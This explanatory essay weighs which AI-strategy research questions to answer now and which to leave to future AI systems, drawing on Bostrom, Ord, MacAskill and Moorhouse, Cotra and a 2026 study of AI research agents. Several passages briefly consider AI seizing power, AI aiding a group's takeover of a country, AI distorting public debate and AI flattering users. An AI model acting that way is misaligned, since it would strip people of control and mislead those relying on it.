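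Bostrom made an early version of this argument in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". He values a discovery by how much sooner people have the information because of it. If a mathematician proves a theorem ten years before anyone else would have, and nobody uses it in those ten years, the proof may not have benefited the world much. Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important but didn't.

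Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI, or even a moderately enhanced human, would be better than today's philosophers at answering the eternal questions. He concluded that people who care about those questions should put some of them aside for a while and work on making sure such successors exist. A footnote limits this advice to some of the best minds. He thought it was probably very good that other people could follow their curiosity wherever it led.

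*Superintelligence odds and ends V* (Haggstrom, 2014) calls this view wise and balanced but points out an odd result. Two groups of mathematicians had announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose the proof would otherwise have taken another ten years. Neither group made any difference by Bostrom's measure, because the other had a proof anyway, but together they brought the result forward by ten years. Researchers who leave a question to others can make the opposite mistake, because each may reasonably expect somebody else, or some AI system, to answer it in time, and then nobody may answer it.

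A commenter on Haggstrom's post asked how anyone could know when a result would be needed. Google's search engine originally relied on a theorem about matrices that was then about a century old. Google would have lost nothing if mathematicians had found the theorem fifty years later, but a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. Haggstrom replied that researchers have to choose what to work on anyway, so they have to guess. The guess is usually easier in macrostrategy than in pure mathematics, because a strategic question tends to bear on a decision whose timing people can estimate.

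In 2014 Bostrom considered macrostrategy urgent. According to *Superintelligence 29*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of a chapter of his book, his two main recommendations were strategic analysis and building a community able to act on it. He thought timeless philosophy could wait while people did this work. Since then, researchers have begun to apply the argument for waiting to strategic analysis itself.

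### The argument for deferral

The guess that AI will multiply strategic research a hundredfold in about five years comes from the essay *Which questions can't we punt?*, which argues roughly as follows.

1. There are more open questions about AI strategy than today's researchers have time to answer.
2. At some point AI will greatly multiply humanity's capacity for this research.
3. People will then be able to answer most of the remaining questions faster and better than anyone can now.
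4. An answer found today therefore does little good unless it improves a decision before that point, or makes the later research start sooner or go better.

Researchers should therefore start with questions about the early part of the transition to advanced AI, even if later questions matter more.

With a hundred times the capacity, a field could do a year's work in less than four days, provided the work could be divided up. Suppose researchers starting today would need two years to answer a question that AI could answer almost immediately in year five. Their research has its full value if a government will need the answer for a decision in year four, but it adds almost nothing if nobody will need the answer until year eight, however important the decision is.

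The essay recommends assuming that questions about aligning superintelligence, governing space or protecting AI welfare can wait, unless there is a specific reason to answer one soon. It makes an exception for work on basic concepts, because AI may learn to do research within our existing concepts before it can invent better ones. It also advises spending a little time on rough answers even to questions that seem safe to postpone, in case they are not.

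Ord's rule of cutting the effort on a topic in proportion to the chance of AI help comes from his reply to this essay. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the essay, accepted the arithmetic but doubted that a discount was the best way to think about it. He suggested that if research on a topic will matter only when AI help fails to come, the researcher should picture that situation and ask what would be useful in it.

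The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose a paper on space governance would do 10 units of good in a typical future without AI help, and none in a future with it. If the two futures are equally likely, a simple discount gives the paper a value of 5. But AI help might be unavailable because one company is keeping its best systems secret and racing ahead. In that case, a paper addressed to the United Nations might do only 2 units of good, giving it a value of 1 today, while a paper written for the company's own staff might do 12, giving it a value of 6. Ord agreed that this reasoning was correct in principle, but thought it was harder to apply when choosing between topics than when planning a particular project.

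They also disagreed about how confident anyone could be that later AI would help. Ord found it hard to go above 90% for most topics, because people outside the AI companies might have no access to the best systems, an idea might need years to spread before a decision, or AI might become good at engineering well before it was good at philosophy. Cotton-Barratt thought higher figures were often reasonable. He suggested that someone living before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that humanity would be much better at thinking about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon. This example supports the claim that the capacity will exist, but it does less to answer Ord's doubts, which are mostly about whether that capacity will reach the right people before they decide.

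### When deferral fails

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today will affect only the years before that happens. They would also postpone most work on nanotechnology and on technology for shaping people's preferences, though they want a few people to become experts now. But they describe three kinds of cases in which leaving a problem to AI would be a mistake.

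Some problems may arise before AI can help solve them. AI might be able to distort public debate before it can help anyone govern such AI. A group might also use moderately capable AI to take over a country. That group would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before that of AI seizing power for itself, because a takeover would be easier for AI with help from people who already had some power.

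**A window of opportunity may close before later AI systems can help.** Governments may set lasting precedents, appoint officials for long terms or lose the chance to strike a bargain while today's researchers are still the only ones available.

**Early work can affect how useful AI help is, when it arrives and who gets it.** Researchers who collect good data and define questions precisely could make AI useful on a topic a few months sooner, which might be very valuable when events are moving fast. Governments could remove procurement and privacy rules that would stop ministers from using the best systems. Early decisions may also determine whether only the heads of a few companies have a superintelligent adviser or whether many people do. They could influence whether that adviser helps a politician pursue purely selfish aims or refuses, and whether it flatters users or challenges them. AI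 companies already write documents that specify how their models should behave, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think the norms in them could carry over to much more capable systems.

The third case is easy to abuse, because almost any research might improve later AI research a little. A useful check is to ask how the AI would do the job without the earlier research. A precise statement of what a minister needs to know, with the relevant records attached, could save weeks when time is short. A fifty-page literature review probably wouldn't, since AI can already produce one in hours.

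### Work that gets cheaper

Some projects can wait even though AI cannot yet do them alone. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a forum post from April 2025, recommended delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes few resources compared with other kinds of work.

Suppose a project needs a year of coding, and better tools halve that time every year. A researcher who waits two years can then do it in three months. She saves nine months of work but finishes 15 months later than if she had started at once. Waiting makes sense if nobody needs the results soon, but not if a window of opportunity may close in the meantime.

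She can often save time without delaying the result. If the project also needs a year of thinking that doesn't depend on the code, she should do the thinking first. The coding will then take six months and the whole project 18 months, compared with two years if she codes first.

Even coding should not always be left to later AI systems. Somebody who suspects a security flaw should look for it before an attacker does. Other researchers may need a tool before they can continue, or a government may be about to make a decision that depends on how current AI systems behave. By building a system herself, a researcher may also learn something that will still be useful when AI writes all the code. Macrostrategy involves much less coding than most technical research, so it gains less from waiting for engineering to become cheaper. But a group planning a large database or simulation could reasonably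 decide now what it wants to measure and wait until next year to build it.

### Unfinished research as a guide

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues instead that work humans could not finish for decades may still be worth starting, because AI systems can take it over. If a line of research has been started, people can ask those systems to continue it. Otherwise, they will have to rely more on AI's own judgement about what to investigate. The paper's main example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions, which has few immediate uses.

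The argument depends on somebody telling AI to continue the work. One commenter thought that AI companies would control most of the systems able to do so, and that a line of research their leaders didn't respect would probably end. Another replied that several companies were at a similar level and sold access to nearly their best models, so outside researchers could use those. A third pointed out that a delay in access would matter more once progress had sped up, when a 90-day lead might equal the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which were released about four years apart.

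Long-term research also takes time that researchers could spend on other work. A critic in the same discussion guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, though he gave no calculation. He also worried that a mistaken theory could mislead later AI systems, and that the argument would appeal to theorists because it justifies continuing their current work. That appeal is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

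A comparison with research on ageing gives better support for starting early. Much of that research follows slow processes for many years, and an AI system in 2035 could not go back and collect measurements that nobody took in 2026. Macrostrategy has a few questions like this. For example, researchers studying how governments respond to sudden advances in AI could interview officials while they still remember what they were thinking. Later systems could analyse the interviews much better than we can, but only if someone has conducted them.

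### What to prepare

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, who led grant-making for technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes a "crunch time" when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research. Without a deliberate slowdown, uncontrollable superintelligence might then be only about 12 months away. She wants people to redirect as much AI labour as possible during that time from making AI more capable to protecting society, including work on alignment, defences against pandemics, and better ways of making decisions together.

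Cotra says the plan needs a period of at least six months or a year in which AI is very useful but not yet out of control. It would fail if AI became superintelligent within days or weeks of reaching some threshold. It would also fail if AI became extremely good at AI research but remained poor at everything else, because people would know that time was short but have no useful help. She thinks the most likely cause of failure is that companies would assign too few resources to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety because it feared falling behind its competitors.

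Cotra advises working first on whatever AI will be worst at when crunch time comes. Factories and stockpiles of protective equipment take a long time to build, however good the plans are. New political ideas also take years to become familiar. A treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down might be the right answer, but leaders are unlikely to ask AI to work out the details if they have never heard the idea. Governments adopt AI more slowly than companies do, so regulators could end up using much less capable AI than the industry they regulate. Grant-makers have a similar problem. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee would typically propose a grant and persuade two or more layers of managers, and Cotra doubts this process would suit a decision to spend a billion dollars quickly on AI labour.

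A more radical version of this approach is to stop trying to answer the later questions and work only on raising the odds that somebody will. People could campaign for a pause, or for companies to stop at roughly human-level AI until it had helped with the remaining problems. They could also look for ways to make AI good at philosophy. This avoids betting on a single problem, which helps if a mistake about any one of several could ruin the future. But nobody knows how to train AI to do good philosophy when people can't agree on which answers are good. People may also ignore a correct answer. Moral philosophers largely agree that factory farming is wrong, but it continues.

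Raising those odds would be hard without studying the problems at all. Someone who has never tried to write a constitution for a society of humans and AI systems will struggle to say what a good one would look like, or to notice that an AI has written a bad one. Managers have the same trouble when they hire for a job they don't understand. A modest amount of direct research may therefore be the best preparation for handing the rest over to AI systems.

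### How well AI can do this research

The argument for deferral assumes that AI will become good at macrostrategy soon enough. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. A commenter on Haggstrom's 2014 post thought that telling a computer to prove the Riemann hypothesis would not be enough, because the most valuable discoveries came from asking new questions. AI has since solved major problems in mathematics, but there is less evidence that it can choose good questions or recognise when it has answered a question that proof can't settle.

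Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers to an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate credit for experiments. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. One paper received 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

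The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the study's collaborators had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the agents showed poor judgement. They began with sensible hypotheses, much like the ones the human authors had started with, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both used less than half of their budget for running the model and finished with papers that they had themselves rated below the standard for acceptance.

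The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Research could improve quickly if AI is already better at recognising bad work than at doing good work, because developers could train agents against the reviewers. But the reviewer the agents relied on most never saw a good paper, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether it was a good judge or just rejected everything.

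Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had co-written the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and had answered the same questions in their own way. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Newer models may already do better, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some. The study is good evidence that engineering ability arrived before research judgement, but it gives little indication of how long the gap will last.

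The result is also relevant to the case for unfinished research. These agents needed little help thinking of hypotheses, so a list of promising ideas might have added little. They might have gained more from a record of what the human authors had tried, why it failed, and what evidence would have been enough to settle the question. Academic papers tend to leave those things out, but researchers who want AI to continue their work should probably write them down.

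### Which kind of problem macrostrategy is

Macrostrategy mostly resembles the research in which the agents failed. A mathematician, or often a computer, can check a proof step by step, but there is no such check for the claim that preventing a coup matters more than preventing a pandemic.

*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, a forum post about alignment research, gives several tests for whether work is easy to hand over: whether people can recognise good results, whether many AI systems can work on it in parallel, whether it divides into short tasks, and whether AI companies can see why it is worth doing. Macrostrategy does badly on the first test. The post illustrates the danger with interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Researchers could explain 40–60% of some behaviour and produce interesting results, but the parts that matter might only appear above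 99%. Similarly, a thousand AI systems working on a question with no clear measure of success could produce many impressive reports without getting closer to an answer.

The field is mixed on the second test because some of its questions are easier to divide among many AI systems than others. Many systems could search historical archives or examine different scenarios at the same time, but a deep theoretical question may need several insights, one after another. Cotra points out that if a hundred AI systems work on such a question, one will find the first insight, and then all of them still have to look for the second. They may find each insight much faster than people would, but a hundred systems won't necessarily be a hundred times as fast as one.

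Some parts of macrostrategy are closer to mathematics than others. A computer could check Trammell's formula for how fast a donor should spend, given his assumptions about the donor's returns and risks, but not whether those assumptions are realistic. AI may therefore take over modelling, data collection and criticism well before it can be trusted to decide which considerations matter most.

The case for leaving strategy questions to later AI systems is weaker if AI can automate AI research before it becomes good at strategy. Suppose AI can automate AI research in three years but needs five to become good at strategy. The world might change more in the two years between than in the previous ten, and leaders would have to rely on whatever people had already worked out. That makes strategy research today more valuable, provided that humans can make progress on the questions.

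### Getting the answers used

AI would shorten only some parts of the payoff lag. Suppose answering a question takes four years, checking the answer takes one, and getting it accepted and used in a decision takes another five. If AI makes the first two stages a hundred times as fast, the total lag falls from ten years to just over five. If that AI is five years away, someone who waits for it will first improve a decision in about year ten, the same time as someone who starts the study today.

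This result would change if people used the five years of waiting to cut the last part of the lag from five years to one. The AI's answer could then improve a decision in about year six. Much of the preparation can be done without the answer, such as explaining the problem to officials, agreeing with them on what kind of evidence would persuade them, and finding out who would have to sign.

Trust in AI advice is likely to be one of the slowest parts to develop. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials can already get impartial expert advice, but often choose advisers for their loyalty or because they know them. Some may follow AI's advice only when they like it. Others may become suspicious of every persuasive argument because they know AI can argue for anything. There is some evidence that AI can change minds. In an experiment MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4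 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. Officials may be harder to persuade than the people in that experiment, because they have budgets to defend and elections to win.

An AI system could earn trust through a record of accurate forecasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest training one on data in date order, so that it could forecast the events of 2016 after seeing nothing later than 2015. They admit this may not work well in practice. The method would also test only predictions that can be checked within a few years, while some of the most important strategic advice is about what will happen over centuries. Accurate forecasts of next year's unemployment rate, for example, might not be enough reason to let the system design a constitution.

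### Five questions sorted

The table sorts five questions by what people should do about them today. "Now" means trying to answer the question, "prepare" means making a good answer easier to find and use later, and "later" means leaving nearly all the work to more capable AI.

| Question | When | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which limits on a government's power would fail if AI replaced most of its soldiers and officials? | Now | Somebody could exploit the gap before AI could help to close it |
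| How can a minister tell good AI advice from bad? | Now | Nobody can safely use AI's other answers without this one |
| What protections should AI systems have? | Prepare | Bad habits may set early, but much of the evidence doesn't exist yet |
| How should humanity divide up other star systems? | Prepare | The division can wait, if nobody claims them first |
| How should we compare futures with different numbers of people? | Later | Almost no decision in the next few years depends on a full answer |

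The question about limits on power is urgent because a law may take years to pass and the people who would gain from a coup will become harder to stop. A ruler who wants to act illegally today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Researchers could list the existing safeguards that depend on such refusals and suggest replacements without needing to understand superintelligence.

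Researchers can also start on the minister's question with existing AI systems. For example, they could give an AI adviser policy problems with known mistakes in the briefing papers and see whether officials notice when it misses them. The results would go out of date as AI improved, but the methods might stay useful for longer.

AI welfare is harder to classify because some of its questions are urgent and others can wait. An AI company may soon have to decide whether to let its models end abusive conversations, and easy precautions like this are worth studying now. A full system of AI rights can wait, and rushing it would be risky. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that giving every copy of an AI system a vote would give most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. Permanently denying AI systems any rights by law could also be a terrible mistake. Early rules should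 probably be easy for later governments to change.

People who study space governance disagree about how much of it can wait. *Which questions can't we punt?* expects lasting deals about distant galaxies to come only after AI can give extensive advice, so it sees little reason to design them now. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that countries will set precedents much earlier. Both views allow for a little work on how to stop anyone from launching probes too soon. If a company announced plans for an interstellar mission in the 2030s, the question of how to divide the stars would also become urgent.

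Comparing futures with different numbers of people is the closest of the five to Bostrom's eternal questions. The answer will eventually matter a great deal, because it affects how much of space humanity should fill and with whom. One participant in the *Superintelligence 29* discussion would have objected to postponing the question, on the grounds that the hardest problems superintelligence raises are about value and that philosophy is the field furthest behind. The answer would be urgent if somebody were about to give a powerful AI system goals that nobody could change. Even then, persuading them to keep the goals open to revision would probably be easier than settling population ethics first. Some philosophers should keep working on population ethics in case AI turns out to be bad at it.
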